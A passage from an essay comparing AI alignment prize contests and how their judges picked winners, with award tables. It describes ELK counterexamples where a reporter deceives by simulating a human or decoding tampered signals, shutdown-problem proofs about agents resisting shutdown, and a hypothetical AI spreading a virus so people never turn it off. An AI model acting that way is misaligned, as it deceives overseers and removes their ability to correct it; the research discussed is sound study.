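ARC also considered a reply entrants might make, that a predictor using both methods might develop its own internal translation between them, which the reporter could borrow. ARC answered that it "seems easy to further assume" that the predictor would do better to spend the same effort improving its new method. This second assumption is plausible, but ARC added it to save the first. The game allowed the breaker to do this as long as the resulting world was possible, so an entrant who anticipated one objection could always face another. The prizes were a way of paying entrants for how many such assumptions they had forced ARC to make.

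### Counterexamples that ARC itself doubted

For some families of proposals, ARC was unsure whether its own counterexample would work. In one such family, Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately the anonymous entrant "P", proposed compressing the predictor's internal state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version would have to keep enough information to answer many questions, but too little to reconstruct the footage. They hoped that a reporter with so little information could not guess in detail what a human would believe, and would do best to answer honestly.

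However, the most efficient compression might come from simulating a human. The compressor could work out what a person would believe about each question and store only that, discarding whatever means nothing to people. The simplest way to do this would be to go through every possible world, and ARC wrote that it was "not clear whether this counterexample is actually computationally feasible". Some settings allow shortcuts, and ARC assumed that one might be available. It also expected that, in practice, the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate a human in others.

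Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal was to test the reporter with hypothetical questions. Training would find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that made the reporter change an answer, for example from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". It would then rerun the rest of the predictor's calculation, ask the reporter further questions, and have a human check whether the new answers made sense together. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that monitors one small part of the predictor as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human as usual. If the signal has been altered, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical and simulates a human who has been told about it. Altering the signal is a very small change, so training would select it, and the reporter's answers would all make sense together.

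These judgments depended on ARC's worst-case standard. A judge who asked only that a method work on the AI systems people are likely to build might have ranked the compression proposals well above others that won the same amount, since ARC said compression did seem to make a dishonest reporter's job harder.

### How much did the list decide?

Besides making fuzzy judgment calls, ARC said it had applied "slightly inconsistent" standards in the first and second halves of the contest and had no doubt made plenty of mistakes. It apologised but said it did not have time to correct them. It also warned that missing a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value, since many interesting ideas had failed to meet the condition about counterexamples.

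Before the contest, Christiano and colleagues had been more confident. They wrote that their method very rarely left them confused about whether a counterexample really defeats a strategy. Both statements can be true, because in the families above ARC was usually clear about how a proposal could fail. The difficult question was whether the failure was new. ARC had to decide this to award prizes, but it mattered much less in ARC's own research, where a researcher who found a flaw could move on without asking whether it was a variation on an old one.

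The list did constrain the judges, and their reasons were specific enough for other people to apply. While the contest was open, someone posted two rough proposals that ARC had rejected by email and asked why they did not qualify. One was to reward the AI for thinking in concepts that humans share. Another reader, who admitted to not being fully confident, explained that this would probably produce a weaker predictor, so developers who skipped it would build better systems. Christiano and colleagues had published this objection, and the reader could apply it without help from ARC.

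But applying the list took expertise. Viteri's *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK* proposed learning a map from the AI's picture of the world to the human's. There are two ways to get from the AI's present state to the human's picture of the next moment. The AI can predict the next state and the map can translate that prediction, or the map can translate the present state and a model of the human can make the prediction. Training would adjust the map until both routes gave nearly the same result.

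Viteri went through ARC's nine features one by one. On severe mismatches between the two pictures, Viteri answered that future learning algorithms would be sophisticated enough to find the relationship. On tampering that no later experiment could reveal, Viteri thought the method should still work but added, "I am unsure about this." A judge had to decide whether such answers handled a counterexample, and two judges might well have disagreed.

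The document is also a revision of an earlier entry, with changes that Mark Xu of ARC requested by email. Viteri won $10,000 in the first round, though ARC's announcement does not make clear which version won. Asking for changes is a sensible way to avoid rejecting a good idea because it was poorly explained, but it also means the result could depend on which entrants the judges wrote to and how well those entrants responded.

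ARC had even more freedom over the size of the awards. The rules did not say how promising an idea had to be to earn $10,000 or $20,000 instead of the basic $5,000. ARC lists both Maria Shakhova and Jacob Hilton under the family of proposals that limited what the reporter could see. In the first round, Shakhova received $5,000 for a proposal and Hilton received $10,000 for one. If those are the proposals ARC placed in that family, it gave one twice as much as the other and published no explanation.

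Prize amounts may also have changed over time. If the final total includes the seven first-round awards, which averaged $10,000, then the other 25 prizes averaged $7,200. Stricter judging or weaker later entries could explain the drop, but ARC did not say which way its standards had moved.

In one case ARC seems to have let an entrant decide how to split a prize. David Dalrymple, who had won $5,000 for an existing proposal when the contest opened, estimated that he would have been half as likely to have the idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, since it did not produce the proposal by itself, and half if it comes second, so the average is a quarter. Dalrymple suggested giving Viteri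 25% of the prize, or $1,250, and wrote in a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that he believed ARC had done so.

### Why so many entries were alike

Several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, and ARC was surprised by their number and quality. But most entries explored approaches ARC had also considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

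Some entrants proposed ideas that the published material had already dealt with. Many suggested having AI assistants help humans label the training data, or having AIs debate each other to expose a misleading reporter. Christiano and colleagues had discussed this approach, and the human simulator they worried about was meant to include all the help such assistants could give. Others suggested using more sensors or making them harder to tamper with, but ARC had published counterexamples to some of those ideas too.

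Other entries came close to a prize-winning idea but changed it in a way that made it fail more easily. One suggestion was to reward the reporter for being useful to a human instead of a second AI, for instance by helping the human predict later footage. But a human simulator is better at this than an honest reporter, because its answers assume that the world works as the human expects. Another suggestion was to train many reporters and keep those that agreed with one another. This helps only if some of them are already honest. If the training favours human simulators, they will also tend to agree with one another.

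The convergence may mean that ARC had already found most of the promising approaches and that few easy ones are left. But the entrants had not worked independently of ARC. They had read the same long report and guidance, and ARC had said that working on the problem was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". People who prepare this way tend to have similar ideas, even when a better idea lies elsewhere.

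This also makes it hard to interpret why nobody won the $50,000 prize, which ARC had reserved for ideas it had not already considered. ARC's researchers had worked on the problem for longer than any entrant, and the contest encouraged entrants to think about it as ARC did. The entrants who followed ARC's guidance most closely were therefore the least likely to win the top prize.

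## How did the other alignment prizes choose winners?

ARC could reject a proposal by citing a counterexample it had already published. The sponsors of the other prizes had no published counterexamples, so each had to compare entries another way.

### Any new idea about alignment

The AI Alignment Prize gave its judges the most freedom. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised it, and Paul Christiano, who later posed the ELK problem with two colleagues, funded it. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) asked for entrants' own work, first published online during the two-month round, with novel ideas about alignment. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, with no minimum length. The organisers excluded general AI research, as well as work on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems unless it dealt with future systems smarter than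 humans. They published no marking scheme, and warned that "Entries will be judged subjectively" and that Christiano would have the final say.

Some readers found this hard to act on. One couldn't tell what kind of writing the organisers wanted, or whether entering was a good use of time. Another suggested that the organisers pick a varied set of existing articles that would have made a shortlist. After the first round, LessWrong user Qiaochu Yuan wrote that it had never occurred to them that a blog post might count. By then there were winning entries to learn from, and Ben Pace of LessWrong advised a losing entrant to read them in detail. Entrants had to work out the judges' taste from earlier results, whereas ARC's entrants could study the objections before they started.

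Entrants who finished early could also get comments on their drafts by email. Berick Cook, who sent an entry shortly before the first deadline, heard from the judges only after the results. But entering early was risky, because most entries were public and later entrants could borrow from them. One reader suggested that Christiano promise extra credit to any early entry that somebody else built on.

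cousin_it (2018), in *Announcement*, gave a sentence or two of reasons for each of the first six awards. (cousin_it is the forum name of one of the organisers.) Scott Garrabrant won the first prize for a classification of the ways a measure can come apart from the goal it stands for, which the judges thought a very valuable way to break down a familiar idea. Vanessa Kosoy won for proving limits on how badly an agent can do when it learns its goals from another agent, because the judges considered such results obviously important. John Maxwell won $2,000 although the judges wrote, "We aren't fans of John's overall proposal". They liked the philosophical ideas that came with it.

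These are all reasonable grounds for a prize, but nobody explained how the judges weighed, for example, a useful classification against a theorem. The judges gave further grounds in later rounds. In the second, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) praised Alex Zhu's posts partly because they had led to a surprising amount of good discussion. In the third, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) were especially happy with the discussion of Alexander Turner's posts on how to stop an AI system causing side effects. The organisers had not told entrants that discussion would count. Discussion suggests that readers found a post worth thinking about, though a famous author or an easy topic can also prompt it.

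When Garrabrant entered the second round, he could not choose between four of his posts because forum users' votes ranked them in exactly the reverse of his own order of importance. He asked the judges to choose whichever post or posts they liked best, and cousin_it accepted all four as one entry. His posts from that round won $4,000. The judges described each post as a small step forward and said that together they made a sizeable contribution, so they were assessing several months of a researcher's output rather than a single idea. The organisers changed this for the fourth round, when they asked each person for one entry, possibly in several parts, instead of a list of entries on different topics.

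The organisers did not ask whether a winner would have done the work anyway. When a reader complained that the top prize in the second round had gone to a 67-page paper that was already in progress, one of the organisers replied that the rules didn't exclude such work and that he wasn't sure how anyone could word a rule that did.

Outsiders could not check the judges' choices either. An entrant asked for a list of all the first-round entries, and cousin_it declined, saying that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. Many entrants had posted links in public, so a reader could have compared some losing entries with the winners, but not entries sent by email. In January 2019, Mowshowitz and Slepnev named the fourth-round winners in *Announcement* without giving reasons, and closed the prize because fewer people were taking part each time. Mowshowitz promised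 to write up the lessons within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one later looked through his posts and found no such write-up.

### A marking scheme that the organisers withdrew

The AI Alignment Awards began with much more detailed rules. A reader copied parts of them into the comments under the AI Alignment Awards announcement, in case other people had the same questions about how the contest worked. About ten undergraduate and graduate students would grade every essay without knowing who had written it. Any essay with a score of 85 or more would go to a second round, in which about five senior researchers would grade it blind again and choose at least three winners for each of the two topics. Both groups would use the same criteria, and these made up the score as follows:

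| What the judges would assess | Weight |
|---|---|
| Understanding of one or more core problems | 25% |
| Ability to explain how the proposal addresses those problems or otherwise advances alignment | 50% |
| Ability to explain the proposal's significant limitations | 25% |

The pass mark of 85 suggests that marks ran from 0 to 100. If so, an entrant with full marks for understanding and limitations would still have needed 70 for the middle criterion, and one with 80 for each would have needed 90. That standard is demanding, but no criterion was directly about whether the proposal would work. An entrant could have passed with an idea that was bound to fail by explaining it clearly, understanding the problem and being candid about the flaws.

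The same reader asked about several contradictions between the rules and the contest's website. The rules allowed 1,000 words and the website 500. The rules described students and unnamed senior researchers, while the website listed four judges, Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, who would read entries as they came in. The deadlines also differed. The organisers replied that they had posted an old version of the rules by accident, and told people to trust the website. Under the simpler plan they described, if they received a lot of entries, junior researchers would screen them and pass the better ones to the senior judges, who would often ask the entrants for something longer. The organisers wanted a 500-word limit so that people could get feedback on an idea before spending weeks on proofs or experiments.

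The judging that followed was somewhere between the two. When the AI Alignment Awards named the winners in July 2023, the organisers thanked four judges for the first round (Thomas Larsen, David Udell, Peter Barnett and Langosco) and three for the second (Soares, Ngo and Wentworth). There were two rounds, as in the withdrawn rules, but with fewer judges in each, and Langosco had moved from the main panel to the screening. The organisers published no scores with the results and did not mention the weights, the pass mark or blind grading, so it is unclear whether any judge used them.

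Five of the seven winners discussed the weaknesses of their own proposals in their summaries, as the third criterion would have encouraged. But this is weak evidence, because the organizers had told people proposing solutions to the shutdown problem to explain how their ideas might fail. Wentworth's comment that he admired Thane Ruthenis's understanding more than the proposal also fits the withdrawn scheme fairly well, since Ruthenis could have earned good marks for explaining how the idea bore on the problem even if Wentworth didn't expect it to succeed. But the comment would fit a judge with no scheme just as well.

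The 500-word limit mattered less than it might seem, because several winners attached mathematics, drawings or a full paper, and the judges read at least some of this material. Paul de Font-Reaulx, for example, won $5,000 for arguing that people can predict one another's preferences because human values form a hierarchy, in which we want one thing because we believe it leads to another. An AI system that learned this structure might be able to predict what people want in situations nobody has considered. Wentworth called this an "interesting and novel-to-me idea", but thought the paper did little to develop it technically.

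The judge was careful to call the idea "novel-to-me". A reader replied that Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist, had already tried to build something similar, a graphical way of reasoning about which values serve which others. If so, the judge had rewarded an idea partly for being new when a specialist in another field had already thought of something like it. ARC's judges also measured originality against what they had seen, but ARC had promised only to reward ideas that were new to ARC, whereas the organisers of the AI Alignment Awards had offered prizes for new contributions to a field.

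Another winning entry shows why it matters whether the grading was blind. Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for a paper on using language models to write tests of other language models. They generated 154 sets of test questions and found, among other things, that larger models more often repeated a user's own opinion back to them. Ngo wrote that the paper "gets the ball rolling" on automatic testing for important traits, although he thought the particular tests were limited. Perez had advised the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three. This removed his financial interest, but the judges could still have favoured the paper if they knew it was his.

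### A proof that anyone can check

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 in the shutdown contest for a short mathematical result. The judges' decision is easier to examine than most because any patient reader can follow the argument. *An impossibility proof relevant to the shutdown problem* gives the full version. It concerns an agent that should pursue a goal well without caring whether it gets shut down. Utility is a number that measures how well things turn out according to the agent's goal, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

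Snyder considered two conditions that such an agent might reasonably meet. Under the first, which he called the sane pure bets condition, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. This is a modest requirement of competence, because the choice doesn't affect the chance of shutdown.

The second, the weak indifference condition, requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it turns out better both when the shutdown happens and when it doesn't, regardless of how each action affects the odds of shutdown. An agent that broke this rule would give up utility in both cases just to change those odds, as an agent that resists or seeks shutdown does.

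Suppose the agent has four options. The numbers are made up, but they follow the pattern of Snyder's proof.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| B | 10% | 6 | 5 | 5.1 |
| C | 90% | 5 | 4 | 4.9 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |

The expected utility of A is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the others are calculated the same way. A and B have the same chance of shutdown, so the first condition requires the agent to prefer A, which has the higher expected utility. C and D also have the same chance of shutdown as each other, so the agent must prefer C to D.

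The second condition settles the other two comparisons. The agent must prefer B to C because B is better whether the shutdown happens (6 against 5) or not (5 against 4). It must prefer D to A for the same reason (1 against 0, and 11 against 10).

The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Whichever action it chooses, it prefers another. No agent with consistent preferences can meet both conditions.

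An ordinary agent that maximises expected utility avoids the circle by ranking the actions A, B, C, D, but this ranking breaks the second condition. D would give the agent one more unit than A whether or not somebody shut it down, yet the agent gives up that unit and chooses A to keep the chance of shutdown at 10%.

In Snyder's own example, an agent bets on a war between Northland and Southland and should not care who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges extra to carry a bet against the country he visits, and he tends to persuade its king to surrender. So the profitable bet is always against the country the courier visits, but the agent could save the fee by sending the same bet to the other country, where it would probably lose. This creates the same circle of preferences. Snyder also showed how to build a problem like this for any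 goal that ranks at least one outcome above another, so a clever choice of goal doesn't avoid it.

Readers could test the proof without being experts on alignment. One suggested that the agent could toss a coin between the two profitable bets, which would give the same expected profit without favouring either country on average. That may be sensible, but it doesn't refute the proof, because the conditions still give the agent cyclic preferences among the original four actions.

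Another reader found a step that needs more care. Snyder tried to derive his second condition from a simpler one, under which the agent is indifferent between two actions whose payoffs match both when the event happens and when it doesn't, even if the event is likelier under one of them. His argument introduces a third action with the payoffs of the first and the probabilities of the second, and the reader asked how one could construct it. The step works only if the agent has preferences about such an action even when it isn't available. This affects how natural the second condition seems, but not the circle.

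The readers disagreed about whether the result matters, and not only on logical grounds. One imagined an AI system that could improve human intelligence either by running careful studies with people's cooperation or by releasing a virus that makes everybody cleverer and also makes them love the AI and never want to turn it off. If both plans carry almost no risk of shutdown and the virus produces more utility, the first condition requires the agent to release the virus. This reader saw that as a reason to reject the condition, so a proof that an agent cannot meet it would matter little.

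Another objection was that a well-behaved agent should want to shut down when its users want it to, rather than be indifferent to shutdown. A different reader wanted to keep the second condition and weaken the first, so that the agent cares only about what happens if nobody presses the button. A defender of the proof replied that this agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button, since it doesn't care about losing the million if someone does.

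Soares, who judged Snyder's entry, thought the result would be "a useful tool for analyzing various proposals". Anyone proposing a solution to the shutdown problem would have to explain which of the two conditions it breaks and why that is acceptable. He added that impossibility results have often shown researchers a way forward by drawing attention to the constraints that matter. This seems right about how such results get used, and even the hostile commenters were arguing about which condition to give up. But Soares could only forecast the result's usefulness from his own experience of the problem, whereas he could verify the proof in a few minutes.

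The largest award in the same contest, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for an entry that was only partly mathematical. Besides proving theorems about agents that resist or seek shutdown, Thornley proposed a solution in which an agent would have no preference between futures where somebody presses the shutdown button at different times, even if one of those futures became slightly better. People sometimes feel this way about two very different careers, and a small pay rise in one doesn't settle the choice. To train this into an AI system, researchers would put it in the same environment many times and reward it for making balanced choices.

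Soares wrote that Thornley had broken the problem into smaller assumptions and argued coherently about which to weaken. He called the entry "a great start", but wanted it to be shorter and to go much further into the consequences of dropping the usual rules of rational choice. *Philosophical Studies* later accepted *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), which contains three theorems that grew out of the entry, so other experts have also assessed part of the work. The acceptance supports Soares's opinion of the theorems, but it is weaker evidence about the training method, which Thornley described as speculative in the entry.

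### A prize for theorems

ALTER's prize relied more on the part of the work that anyone can check. It supported a research programme led by Vanessa Kosoy, which tries to put alignment on the same mathematical footing as machine learning theory. Kosoy had won first prize in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize for an essay describing this programme, and that award helped justify ALTER's prize for carrying it out. Some topics were easy to state, such as how an agent should learn by trial and error when some mistakes cannot be undone, while others required knowledge of Kosoy's earlier work.

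A winning entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or a new and unexpected definition with "an array of natural properties". ALTER listed existing theorems and definitions that would have qualified when they were new, the kind of guidance readers had requested from the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize. These examples made the standard much clearer, but only the correctness of a proof is objective. Judges would still have had to decide whether a theorem was difficult, a definition unexpected and the contribution as a whole substantial.

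ALTER appointed four judges for this prize: Adam Shimi, Alexander Appel, Daniel Filan and Kosoy herself. Kosoy would first choose three finalists. Each judge would then score every finalist from 0 to 4, and the entry with the highest total would win if it had at least 12 of the 16 possible points. An entry could therefore win with a 0 from one judge if the other three gave it full marks, but not with a 1 from each of two judges. If no entry reached 12, ALTER would keep the main prize. It planned to announce the winner but not the scores.

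The rules on conflicts of interest were also stricter than those of the AI Alignment Awards. Nobody employed or supported by ALTER could enter, nor could its board members, the judges, or the judges' close relatives and romantic partners. Kosoy offered to comment on well-written proposals in advance and encouraged anyone unsure whether their topic qualified to send one. She said she ran the contest mainly to hire people who could do this research with little guidance.

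Nobody appears to have won. After the deadline, a reader asked under the announcement whether anybody had entered, and the reply was that ALTER had received one submission and judged that it didn't merit the prize. The reply gave no scores, and Kosoy could have rejected the entry at the first stage, so the four judges may never have used their point system.

A sponsor avoids paying for weak work by keeping the money when no entry is good enough. ALTER's standard was also among the clearest of these prizes, and a mathematician could have estimated in advance whether a theorem would meet it. But a clear standard doesn't make the work easier. A newcomer could enter the AI Alignment Awards with 500 words, and de Font-Reaulx won with an idea that, by his own account, people couldn't yet put into practice. ALTER would not have awarded a prize for that idea.

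### Paying for a change of mind

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest asked about the risks of advanced AI and how soon it might arrive, rather than for solutions to alignment. It belongs in the comparison because its judges assessed arguments that nobody could test. According to the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, it was the spiritual successor to a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that is now defunct.

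Open Philanthropy was using its views on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and what threat it might pose to decide which AI projects to fund, and it wanted to find out where those views were wrong. Its *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) therefore gave 67% of the marks to how far an essay uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about the probability that AGI would arrive by 2043 and the threat such systems might pose. The other 33% went to how far the essay clarified the concepts behind those beliefs. Judges scored each criterion from 0 to 10, and Open Philanthropy warned that a long essay might score lower because judges might find it harder to engage with.

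The judging had three stages. One or two judges first read the essays blind, to remove any that were plagiarised, computer-generated, off topic or out of touch with the existing literature. Between one and four judges then chose at least 24 finalists, and between one and eight chose the six winners. Read literally, the rules would have let a single staff member pick every winner. They mention blind grading only at the first stage and allowed essays that had been online since September 2022, so judges might have recognised some authors.

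Judges under this scheme rated an essay's effect on them, whereas under most marking schemes they rate how good it is. That effect depends on the reader as much as on the essay. For example, two judges might both give an essay 6 out of 10 for clarifying concepts. One has never seen its main argument and gives it 9 for changing their beliefs, for a weighted score of about 8. The other worked through the same argument years ago, accepted it, and gives it 1, for a weighted score of about 2.7. Neither has made a mistake, and the second judge's score may be low because the argument was good enough to have convinced them already.

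This makes sense for a funder that wants to learn, because it has no use for paying to hear what it already knows, but it works less well as a measure of merit. ARC's $50,000 prize had a similar feature, but ARC had published its reasoning at length, so entrants could find out much of what the judges already knew.

In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Jason Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that they liked some essays for their crisp arguments even though they rejected the conclusions. He thought another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, and asked researchers not to treat the results as a guide to the topics that Open Philanthropy considered most promising.

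The two first prizes of $50,000 went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets are not pricing in advanced AI within 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI systems will suddenly stop behaving well as they become more capable. Another winner estimated that, unless something unusual happens, the probability that AI systems will deceive their developers about their goals is below 1%.

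These conclusions were far from Open Philanthropy's own position, so a reader commenting on the results on the EA Forum asked what the winners meant for the organisation's views. Schukraft replied for Open Philanthropy that even the staff who had served as judges had not changed their views "a ton" because of the winning essays taken together. He didn't find it surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview.

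This is hard to reconcile with a scheme that gave two thirds of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs. The essays may have changed beliefs about particular points without altering the overall estimate, or several may have moved different judges by small amounts. Perhaps no essay did very well on the main criterion and the judges chose the best of them. The rules required six winners and set no minimum score like ALTER's, so the judges would have paid out the whole $225,000 in any of these cases.

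Schukraft announced a larger award outside the contest at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy was already funding, received $75,000 for its report on a tournament in which forecasters tried to persuade one another about risks to humanity's survival. He called the report the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. It had not gone through the three rounds or received any points, so the most valuable prize was awarded with the same kind of discretion as the AI Alignment Prize.

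### Awards in 2025 and 2026

Some more recent awards recognize finished work instead of running a contest on a set problem. In 2025 the American Philosophical Association gave its AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers to Raphaël Millière for a paper arguing that current ways of training language models can reinforce superficial responses instead of lasting values. *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*, an announcement from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes the prize as recognizing outstanding philosophical work on AI, a broader standard than any of the earlier contests used. The paper had already appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, which also published Thornley's theorems, so the judges were choosing among work that other experts had examined.

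The corrigibility prizes that Max Harms announced in 2026 also needed no entries. The design is otherwise close to the one Mowshowitz and Slepnev used in 2017. When they closed their prize, a reader asked whether a future one should accept nominations, so that researchers would not have to put their own work forward. Harms went further and chose the winning work himself.

Larger programmes have instead paid for research in advance. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reported in February that Smolin, an economist there, and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University had won a grant from the Alignment Project to research how to design interactions between people and AI systems. Their project was one of 60, in fields from mathematics to cognitive science.

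## What did the prizes draw in?

The main contests drew about 550 entries between 2017 and 2023 and paid out about $625,000. The entries, awards and totals in the table come from the sponsors' announcements. The last two columns show awards per entry and dollars per entry.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Award rate | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under 15% | Under $375 |
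| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | 14% | $405 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 12 (people) | 2 | $10,000 | 17% | $833 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | 40% | $2,000 |
| ARC's ELK prize | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | 28% | $1,391 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 12 or 13 | $66,000 or $67,000 | 10% or 11% | $559 or $568 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | 4% | $1,667 |

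The sponsors did not all count the same thing. For the first round, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, gave the count only as "over 40". For the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev counted people rather than entries. ARC counted proposals, and some people sent several. The AI Alignment Awards announced five honourable mentions and then named six people, so that row has two values.

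The four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize add up to $60,000, although some sources give a total of $50,000. ARC's $274,000 total probably excludes the $11,000 it paid for existing proposals when the contest opened, since two of those payments ($3,000 and $2,000) don't match any of the award sizes in the total.

ARC's award rate looks high partly because it gave so many honourable mentions. Without them, 32 of the 197 proposals won (16%), about the same rate as in the first three rounds of the AI Alignment Prize. Excluding honourable mentions also lowers the rate for the AI Alignment Awards, to 6%. The Worldviews Contest was the hardest to win but paid more per entry than ARC because its smallest prize was $25,000.

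A larger maximum prize didn't reliably bring more entries. The AI Alignment Awards advertised up to $100,000 and drew fewer entries than ARC, which offered at most $50,000. But the AI Alignment Awards also told people to expect most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000, and a sensible entrant would have given that range more weight than the maximum.

### Why the AI Alignment Prize stopped

The first round went so well that the organisers raised the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000. A few weeks before the second round's deadline, Mowshowitz posted a reminder saying that entries were running behind the first round's pace. He wrote that a repeat risked being less exciting and that the organisers hadn't made it clear enough that the contest was continuing.

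The second round recovered to 37 entries, but only 12 people took part in the third. The organisers guessed that two and a half months was too short and kept the fourth round open for five and a half, but that round drew ten entries. They then closed the prize, saying that participation had slowed from round to round and that the prize wasn't worth continuing in its current form.

Part of the decline comes from a change in counting. In the second round, one person listed four entries in a single comment and another listed three. The third-round figure would have counted each of them once, and the fourth-round rules allowed one entry per person. If a few other people did the same, the fall from 37 to 12 was real but less steep than it looks.

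The number of entries didn't recover in the fourth round, even though the payout per entry had doubled between the second and third rounds and anyone considering the fourth could have worked that out. The table therefore doesn't support one reader's view that the problem should correct itself, with fewer entries improving the chance of winning and attracting more people until the number settles somewhere above zero.

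cousin_it, one of the organisers, had an explanation that fits better. He thought few people would do good work for a chance at $5,000, and that prestige mattered more. But a prize loses prestige as fewer people enter, so each poor round makes the next one worse. He could have offered ten times the money but expected that to attract mostly bad entries.

ARC's contest three years later was a rough test of that last prediction. It paid more than four times as much as all four rounds together, and ARC was pleasantly surprised by the number and quality of the proposals. The comparison isn't clean, since ARC also gave entrants a specific problem, worked examples and quick feedback on outlines, and more people may have been interested in alignment by 2022. Still, ARC didn't complain of being flooded with bad proposals.

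The organisers' waning enthusiasm was also a major reason the prize ended. cousin_it said that he had suggested closing it, that the main burden was time rather than money, and that working on a project that wasn't growing was no fun. He still considered the prize a good use of money. Another reader suggested that the early rounds had set expectations too high, and that the last two were a reasonable steady state for a prize of that size.

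That reader had a point, because the organisers had promised at least $10,000 for the fourth round and paid $20,000, more than in any other round. Judging by the prize money, they got more good work from ten entries than they had from forty.

### Would the winners have done the work anyway?

Some readers had given up on the prize for a different reason. One wrote under the last announcement that submitting had come to feel pointless, because the winners would mostly be established people who would have done their work anyway. This reader thought a prize should cause research that would not otherwise happen, but that after the first round this one had simply rewarded the best alignment work of the previous few months. Another had considered writing something for the money but did no extra work.

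They were objecting to low additionality (the share of prize-winning work that would not have been done without the prize). The list of winners partly supports this objection. The 17 awards went to 14 people. After the first round, five of the eleven awards, worth $28,500 of the $45,000 paid, went wholly or partly to previous winners.

But two of the repeat winners said the prize had made a difference. Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 in the third round for an essay explaining her research programme, wrote that without the prize she probably would not have written it, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, and the prize seemed a suitable place for an essay that had none. Scott Garrabrant's winning post from the first round had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written. He told the organisers that he probably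 would not have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it had led to the public posts that followed.

Those two pieces won $12,500 in total, about a fifth of everything the prize paid. That share is a very rough guide to how much of the winning work would not have happened without the prize, because both researchers volunteered the information to people who had just given them money, and most of the other winners didn't say either way.

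The long paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter that won the second round is the clearest case of work the prize did not prompt, since it was already in progress when the round opened. One reply to the reader who complained about it, under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement, was almost certainly from Christiano, because its writer said that a stricter rule would leave the money with him. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and saving some by excluding work already under way would not help with that.

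He also thought such a rule would encourage people to mislead the judges. Suppose two researchers submit equally good papers, and one of them mentions having started before the contest opened. If she loses the prize for saying so, the next entrant will keep quiet about when he started. Every winner would have to make it seem plausible that the prize had prompted the work, and the judges couldn't check.

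This is a good reason not to write additionality into the rules, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the prize wasn't bringing new people in. Another defender of the prize responded more directly, arguing that if a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, a sponsor should expect to spend the first months paying people who were already doing it. The defender expected newcomers with the talent to compete to notice that the money kept coming and work to catch up, which might take more than a year. The defender also thought sponsors should commit in advance to keeping a prize going, so that people could plan six months of work around it.

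The AI Alignment Prize ended after about a year, so it never tested this. At least two readers said the closure took away one of their reasons to write. One had not finished an entry in time for the fourth round and was looking forward to a fifth. The other was a PhD student who had hoped that recognition and a little money would help them release future work.

It was also hard to say who counted as a newcomer. A member of the LessWrong team said that none of the winners seemed to have had a full-time project outside alignment. Alexander Turner, who won in the third and fourth rounds, replied that he had been doing coursework and research on the computational design of molecules when he wrote his first winning post. He had worked on its idea in his spare time for a few months, five to ten hours a week.

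In Turner's account, though, the prize played little part. He had developed the idea for an application to a research centre and extended it for a statistics project. His other winning post from that round began with a comment by the researcher Abram Demski, pointing out what seemed the most damaging flaw in the idea. Turner solved the problem on a flight after about five hours' thought, then spent eight more writing it up. The money may have encouraged him to finish.

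The definition of additionality also leaves out people who tried because of the prize and did not win. One reader commented on the first results that the prize had prompted them to put real effort into alignment for the first time. They were confident that the money wasn't the reason, and guessed that it was the signal that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. An entrant suggested that about 30 people had attempted the first round and then given up because the winning entries seemed more polished than anything they could hope to produce.

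This discussion convinced cousin_it that the money would be better spent getting more people started than rewarding the best work. He thought beginners needed small, gradual rewards rather than one high-stakes contest, so he now preferred something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Someone pointed out that experienced researchers had little time to mentor, and that money was unlikely to give them more.

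### What were the contests for?

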